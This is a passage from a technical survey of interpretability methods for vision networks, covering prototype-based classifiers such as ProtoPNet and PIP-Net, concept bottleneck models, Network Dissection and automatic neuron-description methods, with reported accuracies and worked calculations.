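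*Vis2State* (Jin, Liu and Qian, 2026) separates seeing from computing with a readable description of the image. For a puzzle about pushing a box through a maze, a vision-language model writes down the positions of the walls, player, box and goal, then writes a program that searches for a solution using only this description. If the answer is wrong, a reader can check whether the error is in the description, such as a misread wall, or in the program, such as an illegal move. The program has no access to the image, so it cannot end up finding the walls itself, the way the flexible counting module ended up finding dogs.

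This method raised the accuracy of the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash from 82.3% to 97.8% on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a collection of 1,800 puzzles, and from 35.5% to 49.1% on VisuLogic, a harder test of visual logic. Readable steps therefore do not have to reduce accuracy. But we still cannot see how the model arrives at its description, and it can submit an answer without running a program.

*Beyond NL2Code* (2026), a survey of systems that use code with images, identifies the main bottleneck as "process faithfulness", which is whether the code extracts visual information that supports the answer. It notes that researchers usually evaluate these systems by the accuracy of their answers. Subramanian and colleagues showed that this accuracy reveals little about the steps used to reach the answers.

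### Modules that no one designed

An ordinary network might also divide its work among separate parts without a designer. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, looked for such parts in the weights. They treated each unit as a point, connected units in neighbouring layers by the size of the weights between them, and used an algorithm to divide the network into 12 clusters. They measured the separation by

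n-cut = sum over clusters of (connection weight leaving the cluster) / (total connection weight of its units).

The n-cut is 0 if no connections run between clusters and close to 12 if almost all of them do. Small untrained convolutional networks had an n-cut of about 10.9, so on average about 91% of each cluster's connection weight went to other clusters.

Because a few large weights can create clusters by chance, the study also compared each network with versions whose weights were shuffled within each layer. Large convolutional networks trained on ImageNet were more separable than 99 of 100 shuffled versions, while smaller networks gave mixed results. Networks that are more separable than chance can still be heavily connected, and the first version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), describes its trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute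 sense".

Weights alone do not show whether a cluster of units has a specific function. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) switched off clusters and compared the damage with that from switching off random groups of the same size in the same layer. Clusters were important more often than expected by chance, though they were not always more important on average than the random groups. Units in a cluster also tended to respond to the same image features but not to the same class labels, so a cluster is unlikely to be dedicated to a single class such as woodpeckers.

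In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) froze a trained network and learned which individual weights it needed for one part of its task. In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered for a single class, and removing them sharply reduced accuracy on that class.

Designed modules are also reusable, so a module network can use the same find module for every question that mentions a dog. By contrast, when Csordás and colleagues trained ordinary networks to add two separate pairs of numbers, a recurrent network learned addition twice, with largely separate weights, instead of reusing one procedure as a programmer would. Removing the weights for one sum reduced accuracy on that sum to about 2% but left accuracy on the other at 99% or more.

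The search for modules may also fail because it looks only at single units. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two units' activities and another on their difference. Switching off either unit harms both tasks, but removing only the sum harms just the first. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, searched for such combinations in recurrent networks trained on several cognitive tasks. Their score is high if removing one part harms only the first task and removing another harms only the second. For one pair of tasks, the score was 0.00 when they removed single units that seemed specialised, and 0.47 when they removed the best combinations.

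Saha and colleagues also separated the content of a picture from its artistic style in pretrained vision networks. They tested this by retrieving similar images using each part of the network's features, which shows that the information is separable but not that a classifier uses the parts separately. They also had to choose the two functions in advance, so their method can test for a suspected module but does not list all the modules in a network.

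## ProtoPNet: a bird classifier that compares parts with stored examples

A module named "find[dogs]" may not find dogs. The prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, describes its parts with pictures instead of names. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, designed it to classify a bird by comparing places in a photograph with prototypes, which are stored examples of parts of training photographs. One prototype might be the head of a particular red-bellied woodpecker. The explanation is a list of matches, such as between the head in the new photograph and the woodpecker's head. The class scores come only from these matches, so the explanation is built into the classifier rather than produced afterwards.

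### From a match to a class score

ProtoPNet starts with the convolutional layers of an ordinary network, such as VGG-16 or ResNet-34, and adds two small layers. For a photograph 224 pixels wide, these produce a 7 by 7 grid with a list of 128, 256 or 512 features at each place. A prototype is a list of the same length. At each of the 49 places, the network subtracts the prototype from the features entry by entry, squares the differences and adds them up. This gives the squared distance d², which it converts into a similarity:

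similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε)).

The small constant ε keeps the result finite when the match is perfect. With ε = 0.0001, the similarity falls steeply as the distance grows:

| d² | Similarity |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 similarities, which measures how strongly the part appears somewhere in the photograph. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these highest similarities for each species.

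Suppose each species had only three prototypes, for the head, wing and tail, and its score were the sum of their similarities. A species with squared distances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 would score 4.6 + 2.4 + 0.7 = 7.7, and one with squared distances of 0.1, 1 and 1 would score 3.8. Softmax would make the first species about 50 times as probable as the second, and a reader could see that the head supplied 60% of the winning score. In a real example from Chen and colleagues, a red-bellied woodpecker's head matched a stored head with a similarity of 6.499, and its wing matched a stored wing with a similarity of 4.392.

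### Training in three stages

In the first stage, the convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together. The final layer stays fixed, with a weight of 1 between a species and its own ten prototypes and −0.5 between the species and all others. Training minimises

L = classification error + λ₁ × cluster cost + λ₂ × separation cost.

The cluster cost is the smallest d² between any place in a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training photographs. The separation cost is the same calculation with the prototypes of all other species and a minus sign, so training increases that distance. A prototype of a plain brown wing that many species share would raise the separation cost, because it would lie close to photographs of other species. The cluster cost depends only on the closest match in each photograph, so it does not push the ten prototypes of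 a species towards ten different parts of the bird.

After this stage, a prototype is a list of numbers that doesn't come from any photograph. The second stage replaces it with the nearest list of features from a training photograph of the same species, which gives every prototype a picture. Chen and colleagues proved that this replacement leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only slightly and the top class leads by a wide enough margin.

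The third stage retrains only the final layer, with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero. This discourages reasoning by elimination, in which the model classifies a bird as one species because it doesn't resemble another.

### Accuracy on CUB-200

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. They cropped each photograph to the bird and trained ordinary networks on the same images for comparison.

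| Convolutional layers from | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% |

ProtoPNet was more accurate than the ordinary VGG networks and up to 3.5 percentage points less accurate than the others. Adding up the class scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8% but also tripled the number of prototypes per species to 30. On uncropped photographs, three ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7% individually and 80.8% together.

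Even a single ProtoPNet may rely on more comparisons than a person would want to read. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained it with a different procedure and got a lower accuracy of 70.2%. About 0.7% of the final layer's weights were nonzero, or roughly 14 prototypes per species. There was one negative weight for every four positive ones, so the model still classified partly by elimination. Chen and colleagues had suggested removing prototypes that match the background, which the software detects by checking whether their nearest training patches come from several species. When Schlinge and colleagues did this, they removed about 108 of the 2,000 prototypes, but the rest overlapped the background about as much as before.

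### Similar to the network, similar to a person

The survey *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its final layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network learns and has drawn most of the criticism.

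ProtoPNet measures how similar two image patches are by the distance between their lists of features, but a person looking at the patches cannot tell which features made them close. To test whether this matters, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved all the training photographs of those species as JPEG files at 20% quality, which leaves faint traces that people barely notice. They then trained ProtoPNet and tested it with and without the compression.

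| Convolutional layers from | Same species compressed in the test | No compression in the test |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 81.1% | 49.6% |

The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the compressed half. If the two halves contain about the same number of photographs, accuracy on the compressed species fell by 63 to 72 percentage points. The network had learned to use compression traces as a clue to the species. Its explanations still showed bird parts next to similar bird parts and gave no sign of the compression.

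An ordinary network might well have learned the same shortcut, but the experiment matters because ProtoPNet's explanation is supposed to reveal what the network uses. A similar problem could easily arise in medicine, for example if one hospital supplies most of the images of a disease and stores them in a different format. A doctor would have more trouble noticing a wrong match on a scan than on a photograph of a bird.

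Hoffmann and colleagues also added faint noise to photographs so that a prototype of a bird's head matched the stomach more strongly than the head, while the predicted species stayed correct. In a test on 200 photographs, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches to an arbitrary place in 99.5% of cases with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Such noise has to be calculated for each image, so it is unlikely to occur by accident, but it can completely change the displayed match without visibly altering the picture or changing the predicted species.

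They tried a remedy for each problem. Training on images with added noise reduced the success rate to 34.0% and 27.0%, but accuracy on normal photographs fell from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34. Compressing random training images of all species worked much better. ResNet-18's accuracy was then 74.7% when the test included compression and 76.3% when it did not, and the similarities varied less. This remedy requires knowing about the misleading clue in advance.

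### PIP-Net and prototypes that mix body parts

PIP-Net, which Nauta and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes robustness to such changes part of the training. It alters each image in two ways, for instance in colour, and rewards the network for assigning the same patch to the same prototype in both versions. It has no stored lists of features. Each feature map of the last convolutional layer serves as a prototype, and softmax makes the prototypes compete at every place, so that their values there add up to one. As *MedicalPatchNet* (2025) describes it, the score of class c is then

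score_c = sum over k of w_ck × s_k, with every w_ck ≥ 0,

where s_k is the highest value of prototype k anywhere in the image. Since no weight is negative, a prototype can only count in favour of a class, which rules out reasoning by elimination. The species also share prototypes, so a red crown does not need a separate one for every species that has it.

Schlinge and colleagues compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, another design with shared prototypes. On CUB-200, PIP-Net was the most accurate at 74.0% and used 858 prototypes, compared with ProtoPNet's 2,000. They also slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of the test images, blurred them, and added noise and compression. PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable in both location and strength. But this test used compression at 90% quality, far milder than in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, and did not include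 a misleading clue that predicted the species.

A stable prototype can still respond to several things. In *Personalized Interpretability*, Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues (2025) measure this by purity. They take the ten patches that activate a prototype most strongly and calculate the share that shows the most common body part. With ResNet-50, average purity on CUB-200 was 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.63 for PIP-Net. On average, then, fewer than half of a ProtoPNet prototype's top patches showed the same part, so a user who sees only one of them may misjudge what the prototype detects.

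YoursProtoP splits a mixed prototype in two. A user sorts its patches into two groups, such as heads and wings. The software then copies the prototype and trains one copy on each group, along with the copies' final weights, while the rest of the network stays fixed. In a test on CUB-200, an algorithm chose the ten most mixed prototypes of a PIP-Net and sorted their patches in place of a user. Purity rose from 0.84 to 0.90 and accuracy stayed at 84.3%. These figures are higher than those for ResNet-50 because they come from a newer convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny. On artificial pictures of birds, accuracy fell as the number of splits grew, so cleaning up hundreds of prototypes may reduce accuracy.

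Purity also covers only each prototype's ten strongest matches. Schlinge and colleagues checked the marked body parts in all test photographs and found low consistency for all three designs, with PIP-Net only slightly ahead. A prototype whose top ten matches are mostly heads may therefore match other body parts in the ordinary photographs a user wants explained.

### Evidence from outside the highlighted patch

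To show a match, the original ProtoPNet software enlarges the 7 by 7 grid of similarities to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle that contains the top 5% of values. As with Grad-CAM, each value in the grid also depends on pixels outside its own square, so a rectangle around the head may leave out some of the pixels that produced the match. *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations* (Sacha, Jura and colleagues, 2023) calls this spatial misalignment and proposes ways to measure and reduce it.

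Two of their measures, as Schlinge and colleagues apply them, work by adding noise to the pixels outside the rectangle. If s is the similarity before the change and s′ the similarity after it, then

similarity change = |s − s′| / s

location change = 1 − (area shared by the old and new rectangles) / (total area they cover).

If the rectangle contained all the relevant pixels, both values would be close to 0. If noise in the background lowers the similarity of a head from 6.0 to 4.5, the similarity change is 25%, even though the head looks the same.

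Schlinge and colleagues replaced the simple enlargement with a method that traces the similarity back to the pixels, much like LRP. The resulting highlights were most reliable for PIP-Net, followed by ProtoPNet. ProtoPNet's strongest match moved more when the surroundings changed, which suggests that its prototypes respond to wider areas than the highlights show. How much the better method helps therefore depends on the network. All the networks tested used a 7 by 7 grid, whereas the original PIP-Net used 28 by 28, so the comparison may understate how precisely PIP-Net can locate a part.

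### Prototypes that collapse onto one region

The ten prototypes of a species can also all represent the same part. If all ten match the head, the explanation lists ten matches but gives little more information than one match would. Schlinge and colleagues found signs of this in ProtoPNet, whose strongest matches tended to lie close together in the photograph and to have similar features.

In *This Looks Distinctly Like That*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) attribute the problem to neural collapse. Late in training, the features of all images of one class tend to move towards their average, because this makes the classes easier to separate. Prototypes that follow these features therefore converge too. Earlier methods added a penalty for similar prototypes, but the classification objective can outweigh it.

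Their method, AMP, makes it impossible for two prototypes of a species to coincide. Each prototype u_k is a direction of length 1 in the space of features, and all the directions for a species are at right angles to each other. For features f at a given place, the score of a species is

score = sum over k of σ_k × (largest value of (u_k · f)² at any place),

where the weight σ_k can drop to exactly zero, which removes the prototype. Most bird photographs ended up activating three.

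Prototypes at right angles to each other can still match the same place in the photograph. If the features at the head have a component of 3 along one prototype's direction and 4 along another's, they contribute 9 and 16 to the two prototypes, and both may reach their maximum there. Jia and colleagues therefore added penalties for overlapping and for diffuse heat maps. With ResNet-50, the full method reached 88.4% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 84.0% for ProtoPNet and 85.1% for an ordinary network. These figures are higher than in the 2018 paper partly because the ResNet-50 had already trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of nature photographs. Without the right angles, accuracy fell to 85.2%, and a score for how consistently prototypes match the same body part fell from 76.8 to 65.0. Removing the overlap penalty reduced that score only to 74.6.

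*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the prototypes before training. Each species has five feature maps of its own, which compete with all the other maps at each location through a softmax, as in PIP-Net. The network takes the maximum of each map, scales the resulting vector to length 1 and compares it with a target vector in which the species' five maps are equally active and all others are zero. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1/√5, or about 0.45, if only one of the five maps is active, 0.77 if three are equally active and 1 if all five are. Because the softmax values at each location add up to 1, two maps cannot both be close to 1 there, so the best way to get a high score is to find evidence for the species in several places.

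With ConvNeXt-Tiny, OPAL reached 85.6% accuracy on CUB-200, compared with 84.2% for the ordinary network and 84.3% for PIP-Net. Across nine convolutional networks and five collections of photographs, it matched or exceeded the ordinary network in 39 of 45 comparisons. Using one map per class instead of five reduced average accuracy to about one point below the ordinary network's, so having several prototypes helped.

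Carretero and colleagues call the patch at each maximum the "exact evidence" for its contribution. That is true of the location in the last feature map, but they find the patch in the photograph by simple rescaling, which does not solve the problem of spatial misalignment. ProtoPNet compares a bird with the features of a real training patch. The newer methods, PIP-Net, AMP and OPAL, instead compute a learned or fixed feature and look up patches that activate it strongly. The user still sees example pictures, but the network does not compare the new photograph with them.

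### Predicting named attributes first

A picture of a head doesn't show whether the colour, the shape or the beak matters to the classifier. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, identify such features in words. One network predicts attributes that people have chosen and labelled in the training images, such as "red crown" or "striped wing". A second, usually simple, classifier predicts the species from these attributes alone.

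A user who spots a wrong attribute can correct it and see the effect on the label. Suppose the score for "Downy Woodpecker" is 2 × (red spot) + 1 × (white back), and the network gives the red spot a value of 0.1 and the white back 0.9, for a score of 1.1. If the user sees the spot and sets its value to 1, the score rises to 2.9. Users can't correct ProtoPNet this way, because its prototypes aren't named attributes that a person could mark as present or absent.

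The attribute names are reliable only if the attributes carry no other information. In many of these models, the first network passes the second classifier a value between 0 and 1 for each attribute instead of a yes or no. Values of 0.81 and 0.89 both mean the bird probably has a red spot, but the second classifier can treat them differently. If training rewards the correct species, the first network may learn to output 0.81 for one species and 0.89 for another. Researchers call this leakage. The attribute still looks correct to a user, but some of its effect on the label has nothing to do with red spots, and setting the value to 1 erases the extra information about the species.

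*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) avoids this form of leakage by rounding each attribute to yes or no before predicting the label. It also addresses a second weakness, which is that an attribute named "has stripes" may actually depend on the background, and readers can't check this from the name. The model first cuts the image into parts, such as the hair in a portrait, and blacks out everything else. It then finds the most similar prototype for each part and gives the part that prototype's attributes. A table lists every prototype's picture with its attributes. If only two prototypes have the attribute "red", "red" means that some part of the image looks like one of those two pictures.

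Blacking out the rest of the image before computing any features also prevents spatial misalignment, since pixels outside the part cannot affect the match. The bird experiments lacked this protection because Colamonaco and colleagues treated the whole photograph as one part. In those experiments, the model predicted 90.0% of attributes and 63.4% of species correctly, compared with 89.9% and 63.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model. A network without attributes reached 64.5% of species in the same set-up, so the prototypes are not the cause of the low species accuracy. On portraits, where the model did use parts, it predicted 78.5% of attributes correctly, compared with 81.3% for the ordinary bottleneck model.

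A user can also use the table to correct the model permanently. In one test, the researchers trained it on pictures of coloured digits with some wrong labels, so some prototypes showed one digit but were labelled as another. Deleting these prototypes raised attribute accuracy on correctly labelled images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and relabelling them raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. Such mistakes are easy to see in digits, but harder to find when a prototype is a photograph of a whole bird with dozens of attributes.

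## Network Dissection: naming what single units detect

The units of an ordinary convolutional network have no names, unlike the attributes in a concept bottleneck model, but some respond consistently to things such as lamps, dogs or bicycle wheels. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced a method that searches a trained network for such units and names them automatically.

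### Comparing a unit with labelled concepts

The method needs images in which the location of each concept is known. Bau and colleagues combined several existing collections into one, called Broden, with 1,197 concepts ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. For most concepts the labels mark individual pixels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg can count as "black", "leg" and "cat" at once. The procedure for one unit is:

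1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's feature maps.
2. Find the value that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all places in all images.
3. Enlarge each feature map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above that value. These pixels form the unit's mask.
4. Compare the mask with the labelled region of every concept by intersection over union (IoU).

IoU = (pixels in both the mask and the concept) / (pixels in either).

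The method adds up the pixels over the whole collection before dividing, so one good match in one photograph has little effect on the IoU. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the unit's name, and the unit counts as a detector if that IoU is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask covers 100 pixels, dogs cover 60, and 40 pixels belong to both. The union is 100 + 60 − 40 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 40/120, or 0.33. If dogs instead cover 160 pixels and only 10 of them lie in the mask, the union is 250 pixels and the IoU is 0.04, exactly the threshold. Yet 90% of the mask lies outside the dogs, and the mask misses 94% of the dog pixels.

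The IoU threshold is strict for large concepts. The mask covers about 0.5% of all pixels, so its IoU with a concept that covers 10% of them cannot exceed 0.05, even if the whole mask lies on the concept. A low IoU can therefore mean either a poor match or a good match with a small part of a large concept.

Bau and colleagues found that using other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the 4% threshold.

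Network Dissection also checked its automatic names with human raters. Raters saw 15 images with the regions that most strongly activated a unit highlighted, and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. The test used only units that people had been able to describe. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%. Some of the disagreements were mild, such as "crosswalk" for a unit that a person had described as detecting horizontal lines.

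### Detectors by layer, architecture and training task

Early layers mostly detect colours and textures, and later ones detect objects. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the same project, reports the counts for AlexNet. Of the 57 interpretable units in the first layer, 36 detected colours and 19 detected textures. Of the 194 in the fifth layer, 114 detected objects and 12 detected colours.

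Network Dissection compared architectures by the number of different concepts detected in the last convolutional layer. ResNet detected the most, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. This measure favours layers with many units, and VGG detected the most concepts per unit. Widening AlexNet's last convolutional layer from 256 to 768 units produced many more detectors at about the same accuracy, but going to 1,024 or 2,048 added few new concepts.

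Networks trained to recognise scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, probably because a scene such as a kitchen contains many objects that help to identify it. Networks trained without labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, developed many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input contained no colour. A convolutional network trained together with a recurrent one to write captions developed many object detectors, although its training data contained no object labels.

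The concept a unit detects can change with further training. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, 139 of the 256 units in its last convolutional layer kept their concepts. Another unit switched from detecting white dogs to detecting waterfalls. When a unit's concept changed, the old and new ones often shared a colour or texture.

### The rotation experiment

Naming single units makes sense only if they are more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures of units. Bau and colleagues report that an earlier study had found no such difference, so they tested for one by mixing the units of a layer.

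Take two units, one for dogs with a value of 3 and one for grass with a value of 1. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces them with

(3 + 1)/√2 = 2.83 and (3 − 1)/√2 = 1.41.

Neither new value stands for dogs or grass alone, but no information is lost, because (2.83 + 1.41)/√2 gives back the 3. Bau and colleagues did the same with all 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. If f(x) is the layer's output for image x, Q a random rotation and g the rest of the network, the rotated layer outputs r = Q f(x), and a modified rest of the network,

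g′(r) = g(Qᵀ r),

first undoes the rotation. Every class score, and therefore the accuracy, stays exactly the same. But the rotated layer had 80% fewer different concept detectors. Smaller rotations removed fewer.

Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers from scratch on the rotated output to check whether this network works only because it undoes the rotation. Accuracy reached 51.7%, compared with 51.9% after the same retraining on the original output. They also repeated the full rotation ten times each on a scene network and an ImageNet network, and the number of detectors dropped in both.

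So the directions that correspond to single units are special, forming what researchers call a privileged basis, but accuracy does not depend on having interpretable units. One likely cause is the activation function, which sets negative values to zero in each unit separately and so treats these directions differently from all others. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) supports this explanation. When activation functions singled out different directions, the network's internal values clustered around those instead.

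Batch normalisation, a common step that rescales each unit's values during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate the axes of its internal representation more easily while learning.

Researchers still disagree about how far to trust single units. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) argues that they lack a privileged basis and often respond to several unrelated things, and favours learned combinations of units. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports that the directions of single units lie close to the best ones in convolutional networks, much closer than in the language models it examined. The rotation experiment contradicts the claim that AlexNet's units have no special status, but it compared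 them only with random mixtures, and carefully chosen mixtures might match concepts better than single units do.

### Switching units off

In its slides on Network Dissection, DARPA proposed an "audit trail" that follows the most strongly activated path to an output. But a highly active unit may have little influence on the class score, so ablation is the stronger test.

An early study measured the overall accuracy of networks after ablation and suggested that units highly selective for one class might even be harmful. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) argued in response that ablation affects the accuracy for particular classes, which an overall average can hide.

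Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, carried out the most detailed test, on a VGG-16 that sorts photographs into 365 types of scene. They set units in the last convolutional layer to zero, without retraining, and measured how well the network could still tell one type of scene from all the others. They ranked the units by the damage each caused on training images, then measured accuracy on new ones. For ski resorts the results were:

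| Units kept | Ski resort or not | All 365 scene types |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All but the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All but the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 0.27% |

The four most important units detected snow, mountains, houses and trees. The pattern held for the other scenes. Removing a scene's 20 most important units reduced accuracy on that scene to 53.0% on average, while removing the other 492 instead lowered it by only 3.6 percentage points. The scenes have to share important units, since there are 365 scenes and only 512 units. Each unit is among the top 20 for about 14 scenes on average. Units that were important for many scenes matched their named concepts better.

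This experiment shows that the snow unit affects the label "ski resort", but not that the snow itself does. The unit might also respond to white clouds, and zeroing it removes that response as well. Erasing the snow from the photograph would test the effect of the snow itself. Some further evidence comes from photographs altered with faint noise so that the network called a ski resort a bedroom. The noise lowered the values of the units for snow, mountains, houses and trees and raised those of the units for beds, heads and sofas.

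The 2020 study used a slightly different version of Network Dissection that took the top 1% of values and located concepts with a segmentation program, which outlines objects automatically, instead of human labels. The program's average IoU on objects was 23.4%, so part of any mismatch between a unit and a concept may come from the program. One unit had an IoU of 9% with aeroplanes, but a threshold on its value separated ImageNet's aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, even though the network had never been trained on aeroplane labels.

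### Descriptions without a fixed list

Network Dissection can only find concepts that someone has labelled. If a unit detects splashes of water and the labels don't include splashes, the unit gets a poor name or none. The mask also ignores the lowest 99.5% of the unit's activation values. A polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things, still gets a single name.

Later methods removed the fixed list. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, introduced MILAN, which writes a phrase for each unit. They showed people the 15 images that activated a unit most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units. A version of the captioning network from *Show, Attend and Tell* then learned to write such descriptions. MILAN chooses the description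 d with the highest value of

log p(d | images) − 0.2 × log p(d),

where p(d | images) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. The second term favours specific phrases over ones that fit almost everything.

Hernandez and colleagues measured accuracy by scoring how close in meaning the output was to people's descriptions of units in a network left out of training. On AlexNet trained on ImageNet, MILAN scored 0.38 and Network Dissection 0.24. MILAN still made serious mistakes, such as describing a unit that responded to brass instruments and other things as "noodle dishes". For a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes, its description left out the cupcakes.

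The descriptions were useful for repairing a classifier. Hernandez and colleagues trained one on photographs of ten kinds of object, with the correct label written in a corner of half the photographs. Its accuracy was 58.8% on test photographs with random words written on them, compared with 69.9% on photographs without misleading text. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined with words such as "text" or "letter", and switching off 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading photographs by 4.9 percentage points. Switching off units chosen without the descriptions raised it by less than one point. The 4.9-point gain is somewhat optimistic, because Hernandez and colleagues used the misleading test photographs to help decide how many units to switch off. When they made that decision without those photographs, the gain was 3.1 points.

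*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) names units without collecting descriptions. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, to score how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image in a large set. It then gives each unit the word whose scores best match the unit's activations across those images. The method averages each feature map into one number, so it loses the location of the response.

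CLIP-Dissect was tested on the output units of classifiers, whose correct names are the class labels. Choosing among ImageNet's 1,000 labels, it named 95% of a ResNet-50's output units correctly. On a scene classifier, with both methods choosing from Broden's concepts, CLIP-Dissect named 58% of the output units correctly and Network Dissection named 44%. But training forces each output unit to represent one class, so output units are unusually easy to name. In a human evaluation of 500 randomly chosen units, the description was a good match for 65.5% of them.

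### Testing a description on all images

A description can fit a unit's strongest images and still be wrong. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a unit that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active on the dogs and the cat.

| Description | Active images that fit it | Fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
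|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 67% | 100% | 0.67 |
| Cat | 33% | 100% | 0.33 |
| Pet | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Animal | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

If a unit detects pets, someone who sees only the images that activate it cannot tell that "pet" is a better name than "animal". Checking only whether images of a concept activate the unit doesn't separate "pet" from "dog". IoU is highest for "pet". Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by randomly removing half of a concept's labels or doubling their number, and checking whether the score fell. Only five passed both tests, including IoU and correlation. Network Dissection uses IoU, so its measure is sound in this respect, but the human ratings that supported its names in 2017 used only the images that activated each unit most strongly.

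Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, scored each description of a unit by its correlation with the unit's values across all of ImageNet's validation images. Labelling every image would have cost about $600 per description, so they selected 90 informative images for each description and corrected for the selection, which cut the cost to $0.72. They tested five methods on 100 units from a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer. Linear Explanations did best, with an average correlation of 0.19, followed by CLIP-Dissect with 0.16. MAIA, in which a language model runs its own experiments on a unit, reached 0.12.

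A correlation of 0.19 means that the concept's presence accounts for less than 4% of the variation in a unit's values. Rating errors, which affected about 13% of answers in a pilot study, probably lowered the figures. Oikarinen and Weng developed the two leading methods, though the ranking agrees with the automatic scores. Those scores, which were computed for more methods, were 0.12 for Network Dissection and 0.09 for MILAN on the ResNet-50. Network Dissection probably scored low because Broden lacks concepts, such as animal species, needed to describe units in the later layers of a network trained on ImageNet.

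A single word may not be enough to describe a unit. Linear Explanations can also describe it as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 3 × dog + 2 × cat. In one version, using four or five concepts instead of one raised the automatic score on the ResNet-50 from 0.18 to 0.29, but made the descriptions harder to read.

Work from 2026 continues to address the reliance on the images that activate a unit most strongly. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) notes that even a unit's highest activations may be unremarkable, in which case the unit may have no clear function to describe. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to refine descriptions over several rounds and reports AUCs as high as 0.99 for descriptions such as "hare". The AUC measures whether images generated from the description activate the unit more than other images do. A unit that responded to all mammals could still score close to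 1 for "hare", which is why Oikarinen and colleagues advise against relying on this kind of measure alone.

Neuroscientists have begun to use similar descriptions for brain cells. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) describes neurons in the visual cortex of macaques in words, generates images from those words and tests the images on computer models of the neurons. In the visual area V4, images meant to activate a neuron pushed 96.1% of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images, compared with about 10% for random images. Images generated from descriptions of what suppresses each neuron pushed 97.6% below the 5th percentile. Testing both activation and suppression covers more of a neuron's behaviour than testing activation alone, although a description that is too narrow could still pass.

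## InceptionV1: pictures of what a neuron responds to, and the circuits between neurons

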